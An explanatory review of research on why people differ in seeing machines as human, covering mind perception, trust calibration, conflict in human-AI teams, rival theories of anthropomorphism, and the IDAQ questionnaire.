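# Why people differ in seeing machines as human, and what this does to trust and conflict in human-AI teams

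## What anthropomorphism, calibrated trust and human-AI conflict are

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do this with pets, storms, gods and machines. A driver might plead with a car that will not start, and someone typing to a chatbot might thank it for its patience. Robot researchers most often cite the definition by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. In *On seeing human* (2007), they describe a tendency to "imbue the real or imagined behavior of nonhuman agents" with human traits, motives and feelings. They also stress that people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others, and that some people do it far more readily than others.

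Seeing a storm or a car as human does little harm. AI systems are different because people also act on what these systems suggest or decide, and appraise it much as they would a human's advice, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. A pilot or an analyst who sees a mind in a machine might rely on it too much, or resent it when it disagrees. The evidence on whether this happens, and to whom, is hard to interpret because researchers have used the key terms loosely.

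### Design, disposition and impression

The word "anthropomorphism" refers to at least three things. The first is a machine's humanlike design, such as a face, a name, a voice or replies in the first person. The second is a person's lasting tendency to see human qualities in things of all kinds, which psychologists call dispositional anthropomorphism and usually measure with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ). The third is perceived humanlikeness, which is how human a particular machine seems to a particular person at a given time.

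Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review that found seven definitions of "anthropomorphism" across 57 studies. Most often, the studies gave no definition. One definition quoted in *Humanizing Machines* (2025) applies the word both to the general human tendency and to the humanlike design of robots. Axelsson and Shevlin propose "anthropomimesis" for the humanlike features a designer builds in, and keep "anthropomorphism" for the humanlike qualities a user perceives. They concede that current measures blur the two. The ABOT database, a catalogue of robots, records features such as a nose or eyelashes and uses them to predict how human people will find each robot. These predictions are reasonable for the average viewer, but they cannot explain why two people disagree about how human the same robot seems.

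Explaining why people differ in seeing machines as human requires separating a person's general tendency to do so from their impression of a particular robot. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) distinguish a person's culture, their general tendencies, and the qualities they attribute to a given robot. In their first experiment, with 270 people from 27 countries, the general tendencies predicted the attributions. However, they measured some of those tendencies with scenes of a humanoid robot, so the tendencies and attributions were less distinct in the data than in the theory.

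*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), an experiment with conversational agents, found that an agent's design and a participant's tendency to anthropomorphise were linked to different impressions of the agent. The researchers varied the agent's personality across four conditions and measured each participant's tendency. The design changed how artificial the agent seemed, but the participant's tendency had no significant effect on this. The tendency accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how Machiavellian (scheming and manipulative) the agent seemed that the other factors left unexplained, while the design made no difference. Participants scored very low on the tendency overall, and the researchers advise caution.

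### Mind perception

Seeing a machine as human largely means crediting it with a mind. Psychologists use the term mind perception for judging what mental capacities a thing has. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people rank minds on a single scale from less to more. They collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as which of the two characters is more able to feel pain. They averaged each character's ratings and then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together.

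The 18 mental capacities fell into two groups. Eleven made up experience, the perceived capacity to feel, and included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The other seven made up agency, the perceived capacity to plan, reason and act on intentions, and included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high in agency and low in experience. Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl in agency, and close to the dead woman in experience.

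The distinction matters because each dimension is linked to different moral judgements. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with its agency and only 0.22 with its experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. This pattern suggests that people may blame a machine they think clever but unfeeling, but are unlikely to feel much sympathy for it.

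Those figures compare 13 characters, using ratings averaged over all respondents. Between individuals, the link can be close to zero. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. Of those whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent gave some fault to the AI system itself. But the amount of fault a person gave the AI correlated only 0.12 with the agency, and 0.11 with the experience, that they saw in the AI systems they used every day. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The measure of agency and experience was brief and covered familiar systems rather than the ones in the cases, so it may have missed how people saw the AI they were judging.

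Most people attribute rather little mind to current machines. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate the agency and experience of 26 entities from 0 to 100. Among the machines, agency ratings ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy; an adult human scored 94. The machines' experience ratings ranged from 5 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 17 for the puppy, and ChatGPT's did not differ significantly from a rock's. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, two-thirds of participants rated their everyday AI systems zero for both pain and pleasure, but an average near zero conceals the third who did not.

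Two dimensions may also be too few. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that agency and experience may capture how people tell one kind of being from another, but not how they divide up mental life itself. They propose that people divide it into body, heart and mind. Research on machines has mostly kept to agency and experience, which is adequate as long as the pair isn't treated as a full account of what people think about minds.

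### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's much-cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. The agent may be a machine or another person. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output, such as following, checking or overriding it. According to the review, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but work by hand because there is no time to engage it, or doubt a system but follow it because he is tired and checking takes too much effort. A log of who followed the machine is therefore only indirect evidence of trust.

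*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) observes that the word "help" in the definition is ambiguous. A calculator helps an engineer by giving correct results, while a colleague helps by understanding what the engineer wants and acting in good faith. Performance trust is trust in a machine's competence and reliability, and relationship trust is trust in its good will, sincerity and ethics. Most trust scales for robots mix the two, which is a problem here because seeing a machine as human could plausibly affect one and not the other.

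Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Their examples predate current AI systems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted the navigation system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

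Miscalibration can be hard to see, as this invented example shows. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either follows it or gives the opposite one, so overriding a wrong answer always produces a right one.

| | Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | Team's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 78 | 17 | 78 + 3 = 81 |
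| Person B | 45 | 5 | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Perfect calibration | 80 | 0 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

Person A scores 81, slightly better than the AI would alone, and would seem competent to anyone who saw only that score. But A overtrusts the AI, accepting 17 of its 20 wrong answers. Person B's undertrust does show in the total score, because B rejects 35 correct answers. Yet B is better than A at telling good answers from bad. B follows the AI in 56 per cent of the cases where it is right and 25 per cent of those where it is wrong, a gap of 31 points, compared with about 13 for A.

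Matching reliance to the machine's average record is also not enough. Someone who followed this AI in 80 cases out of 100, chosen blindly, would typically follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and would score 68. A score of 100 requires trust that rises and falls with the machine's capability from case to case, which Lee and See call specificity. It also requires some sign that an answer is wrong. Without such a sign, the best anyone can do is follow the AI every time, and A's habits look nearly sensible. A fair test of overtrust therefore has to include errors that an attentive person could catch.

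### Conflict in human-AI teams

A person who overrides a machine disagrees with it, and research on human teams provides terms for describing disagreements. Jehn (1997), in *A qualitative analysis of conflict types and dimensions in organizational groups*, interviewed and observed six work teams and distinguished conflicts over the task, relationships and process. Bendersky and Hays (2012), in *Status Conflict in Groups*, added disputes over people's relative standing in the group. Matthews and colleagues apply all four types of conflict to machines.

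Task conflict is disagreement about the work itself. For example, an analyst may dismiss a burst of network traffic as a false alarm while the AI classifies it as an attack. Relationship conflict is friction over how one party regards or treats the other. Matthews and colleagues cite people who dislike robots and so work with one reluctantly, whatever it recommends. Process conflict concerns who does what, as when a human team member thinks a robot has taken over a role that belongs to a person. Status conflict concerns rank, and could arise if a robot assigned a trained professional to clean up after it. All four kinds of conflict can occur even if only the human feels anything. Matthews and colleagues admit that evidence for humanlike conflicts with machines is limited, and they extrapolate part of their case from human teams.

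A person handles a disagreement with a machine well by asking what its answer is based on, comparing that evidence with their own, and going with the stronger case. One way to fail is to ignore the machine, as Person B did in discarding 35 answers. Operators of older automation commonly did this, according to Matthews and colleagues. People who ignore the machine lose both its correct answers and the chance to learn when it is reliable. Another way to fail is to give in to the machine, as Person A did in making 17 errors. When the machine has authority over the decision, people have to give in, and Matthews and colleagues expect a dispute about the task to turn into resentment.

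Taking offence is a different kind of failure, because the person stops asking whether the machine's answer is correct and starts asking whether the machine has shown disrespect. This may harm a team's performance. In the teams Jehn studied, relationship and process conflict hurt performance, whereas the effect of task conflict depended on how members handled it, and strong emotion made it worse. If people who see an AI as a teammate take offence more easily than those who see it as a tool, anthropomorphism would be one cause of this harm.

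### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can use theory to explain why readiness to anthropomorphise should affect trust or conflict, and to identify what result would count against the idea, but theory cannot show that the effect exists. With questionnaires, they can measure the tendency in many people at once and correlate it with the trust those people report, but a correlation does not establish the cause. People who see a machine as human may come to trust it, people who trust it may come to see it as human, or something else, such as loneliness, may produce both.

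Experiments address this by randomly assigning participants to different versions of a machine, so that the groups differ systematically only in the version they use. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a more humanlike design made an AI feel more human to users but did not change their judgement of its competence. Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the design caused the AI to feel more human.

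Researchers cannot assign people a readiness to anthropomorphise in this way, so its link with trust remains a correlation even inside an experiment. But an experiment can test the trait as a moderator, a factor that changes how strongly one thing affects another. In research on people described by Matthews and colleagues, trust predicted cooperation more strongly when private and common interests clashed, which makes the clash a moderator. Similarly, a humanlike voice might raise trust considerably in people who anthropomorphise readily but barely in others.

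Records of use, such as chat logs and incident reports, show what people do when no researcher has set the task, sometimes over months and with something real at stake. Interviews add the reasons people give. But people choose which machines they use and what for, so differences between users may reflect those choices. Logs also don't show what people believe, since someone who writes "thank you" to a chatbot may think it has feelings or may just be polite.

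## Why people see minds in machines, and experiments with simple ones

According to the best-known psychological theory of anthropomorphism, people infer that a thing has a mind, and do so more readily when they want to understand it or want company. A rival theory explains social behaviour towards machines, such as thanking a chatbot, as a habit that needs no belief in a mind. A newer account gives more weight to what people learn from their culture about spirits, minds and objects. The theories lead to different predictions about who is most likely to see a machine as human, and even about whether people vary much. Researchers have tested them mainly with simple things, including cartoon shapes, alarm clocks that run away, desktop computers and a small robot with no limbs.

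### The three-factor theory

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* that anthropomorphism depends on one kind of knowledge and two motives. They start from the idea that people reason about unfamiliar things by comparing them with familiar ones, and people are most familiar with being human. When someone meets a device whose workings she does not know, she is therefore likely to think first of what she knows about herself and other people, and to use it to guess what the device is doing and why.

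People draw more readily on what they know about humans when a thing looks or moves like one. How much they do so also depends on the person. Young children should do it most, according to *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), because they form an idea of themselves and of humans before they know much about anything else, and they grow out of the habit only as they learn. By the same reasoning, an adult who understands a machine should anthropomorphise it less than a novice does. Age may not fully explain the pattern even in children. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes it as one found in industrialised, urban cultures, where children may have little to do with animals.

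The first of the two motives is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Imagining that a machine has a mind helps to satisfy this wish because it gives people a way to predict what the machine will do. Waytz quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method, which is to assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player can do this with a computer ("it wants my queen") without knowing any of its code. The theory therefore predicts that people will anthropomorphize more if they strongly desire control or tolerate ambiguity badly, and that almost anyone will do so more when their machine behaves oddly.

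The other motive is the wish for company, called sociality motivation. A person who lacks human contact can partly make up for this by treating a pet, a god or a gadget as a companion. Lonely people and those who fear rejection by people close to them should therefore anthropomorphise more than others.

Both motives vary over time. Loneliness can last for years or for a weekend, and a computer that crashed on Monday may work perfectly on Tuesday. The theory therefore covers temporary states as well as a lasting trait. Someone who is not generally inclined to anthropomorphise might still plead with a printer just before a deadline.

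### Habit and culture as rival explanations

Nass and Moon argued instead that people treat computers socially out of mindless habit. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), they reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, returned their favours and reacted to their "personality", and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. In their view, a cue such as a reply in words sets off a well-practised social habit, and the person does not stop to consider whether it makes sense here. They also gave an example that involved no conversation. People judged the content on a television set presented as a specialist to be better than the content on a generalist set, though they are unlikely to have thought the television had a mind.

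In an earlier Stanford seminar, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. He called this sort of behaviour anthropomorphism. The later work kept the word for a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities, so in this narrower sense a person can be polite to a computer without anthropomorphising it.

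Nass and another colleague, Byron Reeves, also offered an evolutionary explanation for the habit, as Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was alive and usually human. Brains adapted to that world respond to social cues automatically, and a few decades of computing are too short to change them. Reeves and Nass held that all people respond this way, whatever their age or knowledge, and that it takes effort to respond otherwise. If they are right, people who are more ready to anthropomorphise differ from others mostly in what they say about machines, and little in how they treat them.

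At the other extreme, the integrative framework of Spatola and colleagues treats learned beliefs as the foundation. It places animism, the belief that spirits exist in all material things, at the level of culture. Animism shapes three tendencies that vary from person to person: mentalisation (explaining behaviour by mental states), humanisation (placing a thing closer to the category "human") and what the researchers call spiritualism (granting it a soul or spirit). These tendencies in turn shape how much emotion, intention and thought someone attributes to a particular robot.

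In their second experiment, Spatola and colleagues compared 153 people from Korea and Japan with 160 from Germany and the United States. The East Asian participants reported more animism, but the difference accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation. The groups differed more in how their beliefs were linked. Western participants with more animist beliefs tended to see a robot as closer to a human, and the statistical model explained 13 per cent of the variation in humanisation but under 4 per cent in mentalisation. Among the East Asian participants, it explained 12 per cent of the variation in mentalisation and almost none in humanisation. The researchers infer that Western participants take the question "Does this robot have a mind?" to mean something like "Is it like a human?", while East Asian participants take it to mean something like "Can it think and feel?"

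That is a useful warning for anyone who compares questionnaire scores across countries, but the framework is less well supported as an explanation of why people differ. All the links are correlations. The links from spiritualism to emotion and thought appeared in the first experiment but not in the second, where spiritualism and mentalisation correlated so closely (0.73) that they are hard to treat as separate tendencies.

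The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Who should treat machines as human most | What familiarity with the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Three-factor theory | People who know little about the machine, want control or are lonely | Reduce the effect, as better knowledge replaces the human comparison |
| Mindless habit | Everyone about equally, given social cues | Nothing |
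| Integrative framework | People whose culture and own beliefs grant minds or spirits to objects | No clear prediction |

A good test between habit and inference would measure both what people think of a machine and how they treat it. If people who deny the machine any mind are just as polite to it as people who grant it one, habit would be the better explanation. If politeness instead rises with the amount of mind people see, and both rise when the machine becomes unpredictable, the evidence would favor the three-factor theory. The effect of culture is harder to separate, because the three-factor theory already allows for some of a person's knowledge about non-human things to come from culture. A difference between two societies would suggest a separate effect if it matched their animist beliefs and remained among people who were equally familiar with robots, equally lonely and equally keen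 to predict what the robot will do.

### Moving shapes and ELIZA

The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel ran the first well-known experiment in 1944. They showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a screen and asked them to describe it. Waytz recounts that all but one of some 30 viewers told a human story in which the shapes had motives and feelings. Heider later wrote that the film seen purely as movement was "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that seeing motives in the shapes gave it structure.

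His explanation is close to effectance motivation, but the experiment doesn't test it, because everyone in that group saw the same film and the experiment didn't vary how much they needed to understand it. Nearly all viewers responded alike, so the result also doesn't help explain why people differ. Some of the storytelling may come from language, since "The triangle chased the circle" is much easier to say than a list of positions and speeds, and a viewer can say it without believing that the triangle has intentions.

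A later experiment with marbles came closer to testing the theory. Some participants used an electromagnet to move the marbles, while others only watched them move. Waytz reports that participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, and that those who only watched did so significantly more often. The theory predicts this, since people who control a thing don't need to imagine that it has a mind to explain what it does. But the results were based on counting words in the descriptions, and Waytz and colleagues point out that the participants without control may simply have had more to say.

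The most repeated story about simple programs is about ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, after a few exchanges with the program, asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed at how quickly ordinary people could form delusions about a computer.

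There is good reason to doubt that Weizenbaum's secretary believed the program had a mind. By his own account, she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. Someone typing about private matters might well want her employer out of the room even if she knew the program had no mind, just as she would if she were writing a diary. The story is also one man's recollection of one user, told in a book that warned against trusting computers with human roles. It is at least as good an example of someone treating a machine socially out of habit as of someone believing it has a mind.

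### Politeness to computers

Nass and his colleagues tested the habit theory more carefully in 1994. People give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. The researchers wanted to know whether people extend this courtesy to computers.

Their participants, students at Stanford University, worked through 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer, then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer showed everyone the same score, 8 out of 12, along with praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the sessions, one group on the same computer, a second on an identical computer in another room, and a third on paper. The researchers had kept the machine as plain as they could. It had no face or voice, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

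Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on a ten-point index, and those who answered on the other computer gave it 4.5. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind, but each group had only 10 people, and very small experiments often produce exaggerated figures. The students used computers daily, but in the early 1990s that mostly meant email and word processing, and a machine that commented on their work was new to them.

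Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7. With a sample of that size, a small effect could have gone undetected, but an effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation was unlikely to be missed. Heyselaar also found no difference in how much the two groups' ratings varied. In 1994, ratings had varied less among the students who answered on the same computer, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign of white lies.

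Heyselaar concludes that the habit theory may hold only for technology that is still new. But she also notes that users today may assume computers share everything through the cloud, so they may not have seen the second computer as neutral and may have been polite to both. The averages are consistent with this, since both of her groups rated the computer about as highly as the original "polite" group had, although students in another country, three decades later, might have had other reasons for doing so. A paper questionnaire would have helped most, but Heyselaar left it out because she thought paper and screen differ in too many ways.

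Heyselaar's explanation from novelty fits several other results. She lists studies that found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005, to the voice assistant Alexa and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But a chatbot may not have been more familiar in 2003 than a satnav was in 2005, and sorting technologies into new and old after seeing the results can make almost any pattern fit. Studies that follow the same users over time are more convincing. She cites one in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation.

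More recent work on robots has added to the doubts. *One size fits all* reports an attempt to use robots in a standard test of how considerately people treat each other. Participants were less considerate towards the robots than people are towards each other, even after the researchers adapted the task. The habit theory may still apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) starts from that expectation, because chatbots are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the theory would apply only until chatbots become familiar.

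The claim that everybody responds this way regardless of experience has held up worst. A response that fades with familiarity, or that varies with where people think their answers go, is affected by what they know. This brings the habit theory closer to the knowledge factor in the three-factor theory, which predicts that newcomers to a technology will see it as more human than experienced users do. It also means that we cannot dismiss differences between people as mere differences in how they talk.

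### Unpredictable gadgets and robots

In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79 per cent of respondents said they scolded their computer when it did not do what they wanted, and 73 per cent said they cursed it. Habit could explain the cursing, so Waytz and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine that malfunctions also seems to have more of a mind. It should if people attribute minds to things to make sense of what they cannot predict.

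The researchers first asked students how often their computers gave trouble. Among 49 students, those who reported more problems were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52. In a second group of 63, who were asked whether the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. The wording may explain part of the drop, since English speakers say that an unruly thing "has a mind of its own" without meaning it literally, but few would speak so casually of its beliefs. People who understand computers poorly might also have more trouble with them and think about them differently, so the researchers then varied predictability themselves.

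In the next study, 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, but that they could not choose which. Each participant read about 15 predictable and 15 unpredictable gadgets. Each gadget was described as predictable to half the participants and unpredictable to the other half, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result. The instructions asked people to take the questions literally.

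Participants rated how much the gadgets had such things as intentions, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect a better opinion of them. The difference was consistent, but both averages were near the bottom of the scale, so participants saw little sign of a mind even in gadgets such as an unpredictable alarm clock.

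Waytz and colleagues ran the brain-imaging study because people might give such ratings as a figure of speech. Twenty-three people learned which of 32 gadgets were predictable, repeating a quiz until they got every one right. Then, in a scanner, they had six seconds to rate how far each gadget had a mind of its own. On a five-point scale, unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 and predictable ones 1.58. The difference in brain activity between the two kinds stood out in one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and is often active when people think about what others have in mind. Its activity rose and fell with that of other regions linked to thinking about minds. Activity did not differ in regions linked to seeing living movement or registering surprise.

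Waytz and colleagues infer that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a metaphor. But they acknowledge that the same region also takes part in processing rewards and detecting failed predictions, so activity there does not prove that someone is thinking about a mind. The other regions they found overlap heavily with the network that is active when a person rests. The analysis also relied on averages, which concealed that unpredictability evidently doesn't affect everyone's ratings. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating, whether or not it was predictable, and the researchers had to leave them out when they related brain activity to ratings.

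Another experiment used a machine's behaviour instead of descriptions. At a science museum in Chicago, 55 visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers were random, split evenly between "yes" and "no" for some visitors and eight to two in one direction or the other for the rest. The evenly split version scored 1.87 out of 5 for humanlike mental qualities, against 1.57 for the mostly-"yes" version and 1.26 for the mostly-"no" version. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-"no" versions was statistically reliable. Mostly-"no" answers might have seemed mechanical for some reason other than predictability, so the evidence that unpredictability makes a machine seem humanlike is weaker than the overall result suggests.

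Waytz and colleagues varied the person's motive rather than the machine. They showed 63 people videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before R1 finished what it was doing. Some participants were offered a dollar for each correct guess about what came next, while the others just watched. Those who had to guess rated R1's mental qualities at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for the rest. This is the most direct evidence that wanting to predict a machine makes it seem more human. But the paid group also tended to rate R1 as more efficient, though not as more useful, durable or strong, and the analysis did not show that payment raised the ratings of mental qualities more than the other ratings combined. Being paid to watch closely may have improved people's opinion of the robot in general, not only of its mind.

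The last study in the series is the most relevant to trust. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, then described two of them as if they were human and the other two as a detached observer would. They felt that they understood and could predict the two they had humanised better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nobody tested whether they actually could. Waytz leaves open whether anthropomorphism gives people mastery or an illusion of control. If it is an illusion, people could become more confident that they understand an erratic machine without understanding it any better, which is one way overtrust might start.

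These experiments show what happens on average when a machine or a task changes. Less evidence supports the prediction that people who most want control will anthropomorphise most. In 2008 Epley, Waytz and others measured participants' desire for control and asked them to rate two dogs, one of which moved less predictably. People with a high desire for control rated both dogs as more human than other participants did, and participants in general tended to rate the less predictable dog as more human. But the study didn't involve machines, and, as Waytz and colleagues later conceded, the two dogs differed in many ways.

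Other researchers have found similar results. In an experiment by Eyssel and colleagues that Waytz describes, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected a predictable one. In another experiment, people who played money games with an unknown partner were more likely to think it was an intentional agent, not a mindless computer, when they lost or received an unfair share. People seem to look for someone to blame when an outcome is bad, so in human-AI teams a machine's errors may make it seem more human.

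Of the three factors, the wish to understand has the most consistent experimental support. The effects are modest, many of the samples are small, and one research group produced much of the evidence.

### Moving in step with a robot

Unpredictability and likeness to humans can work against each other. A robot that copies a person's movements is more like that person, which should make people think of what they know about humans. Some evidence supports an effect of likeness, since people anthropomorphise an animal, a robot or a cartoon blob more when it moves at about human speed. But a robot that copies is also predictable, and one that moves independently may seem to have a will. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) tested these two ideas against each other in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*.

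Heijnen and colleagues analysed data from 53 people, who each came to the laboratory twice, a week apart, and sat with QBo, a robot under half a metre tall with a round head and no limbs. In one session the person and the robot moved their heads in synchrony, and in the other they avoided copying each other. The robot led for about half the participants, and the person led for the rest. Afterwards the researchers measured anthropomorphism in several ways, including two questionnaires about QBo's mind and a task in which participants decided how much of a sum between 2 and 20 euros they would give to the robot.

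Synchrony had no reliable effect on any of these measures. On the shorter questionnaire, scored from 5 to 35, averages were between 8 and 9 in every condition. People offered the robot between 24 and 33 per cent of the money, with no clear pattern. A reaction-time task also showed no effect on anthropomorphism, though it was perhaps the least suitable measure. It detects whether people take account of a partner beside them, and other researchers have found that people respond the same way to a wooden hand and a Japanese waving cat.

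The result is only weak evidence against either idea. Heijnen and colleagues calculated that the data favoured a model without synchrony over one with it by about 4 to 1 for the money offers, but by only 2 to 1 or less for the questionnaires, which is close to undecided. The design may also have weakened the contrast. When participants led, the researchers told them in advance whether the robot would copy them, so a robot that did not copy was hardly a surprise. If likeness and unpredictability both matter, their effects could also have cancelled out.

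People who saw more of a mind in QBo also offered it more money. This bears on the dispute between habit and inference, because if social behaviour towards machines were entirely habitual, one would not expect it to vary with what people think of them. The finding is a correlation in a small sample, though, and needs repeating.

### Loneliness and gadgets

The familiar idea that lonely people see more humanity in things rests largely on *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), by Epley, Akalis and colleagues. In its three studies, chronically lonely people attributed more humanlike qualities to gadgets, and people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely described pets as more human and expressed more belief in supernatural beings such as God. A review, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), counts this evidence as favourable and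 notes that the extra qualities people saw in pets were supportive ones, such as being thoughtful and sympathetic. This fits the theory well, because a lonely person who wants company would look for sympathy in particular.

In an early replication, *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the link between loneliness and seeing gadgets as human in a larger sample of 178 people. It also included an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, in which some participants thought about a person they were close to and others about an acquaintance. All of them then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. Those who had thought about someone close anthropomorphised less. Because the comparison group also thought about a person,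 the effect seems to come from closeness and not just from thinking about someone.

In a larger and stricter test, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) did not find robust evidence that chronic loneliness is linked to anthropomorphism of gadgets and pets or to belief in supernatural beings. PCI RR (2024), a community of scientists that reviews study plans before the research begins, lists the sample as a large American online one. It also reports that the team produced none of the data until reviewers had accepted the plan, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a positive answer.

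Xiao and colleagues also had problems with the measures, as they explain in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*. Many participants chose the lowest possible answers, and the questions meant to measure a single tendency were only weakly related to one another. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no feelings, there is little variation for loneliness to predict. So the failure could mean that lonely people are no different, or that these questions cannot detect the difference. Neither reading supports the original study, from which the questions were taken. The replication did not repeat the experiments that made people feel lonely or reminded them of someone close, because it examined only correlations with chronic loneliness.

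A study of 217 adults, *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, used a different questionnaire and again found that lonelier people currently anthropomorphised more. A rise of one standard deviation in loneliness went with a rise of 0.21 in anthropomorphism, after adjusting for age, sex, autistic traits and the number of people in someone's social life. But people with more social ties also scored higher, by 0.29 on the questionnaire as a whole. The link with social ties was clearest in people's memories of childhood, which may be inaccurate. If people see minds in things to make up for missing company, those with plenty of company should do it less. Perhaps sociable people look for contact everywhere. The wish for company would then matter, but loneliness would be a poor sign of it.

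## Questionnaires that measure how readily a person anthropomorphises

Studies of loneliness have disagreed partly because they asked people different questions, and any claim about who anthropomorphises most has the same problem. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced the usual measure, the IDAQ. Respondents rate how far animals, machines and natural things have human mental qualities.

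### Scoring the IDAQ

Each of the 15 scored items pairs a thing with one of five qualities: free will, intentions, emotions, consciousness or a mind of its own. One item is "To what extent does a car have free will?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models answer such questions, sorts the items into five about animals, five about technology and five about nature. Each quality appears once in each group. The ratings below, from one respondent, Ana, are invented.

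| Quality | Animals | Nature | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | the average fish: 4 | the average mountain: 0 | a car: 0 |
| Intentions | cows: 6 | the wind: 0 | technology in general: 1 |
| Emotions | a cheetah: 8 | the environment: 2 | a television set: 0 |
| Consciousness | the average reptile: 6 | the ocean: 1 | the average robot: 2 |
| A mind of its own | the average insect: 3 | a tree: 2 | the average computer: 3 |
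| Sum | 27 | 5 | 6 |

Ana's total is 38 out of 150. Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026), in *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, surveyed 163 adults about robots as pets and found an average score of 50.5, with a range of 8 to 114 and a standard deviation of 22.1. Ana's score is a little over half a standard deviation below that average. More than two-thirds of her points come from animals.

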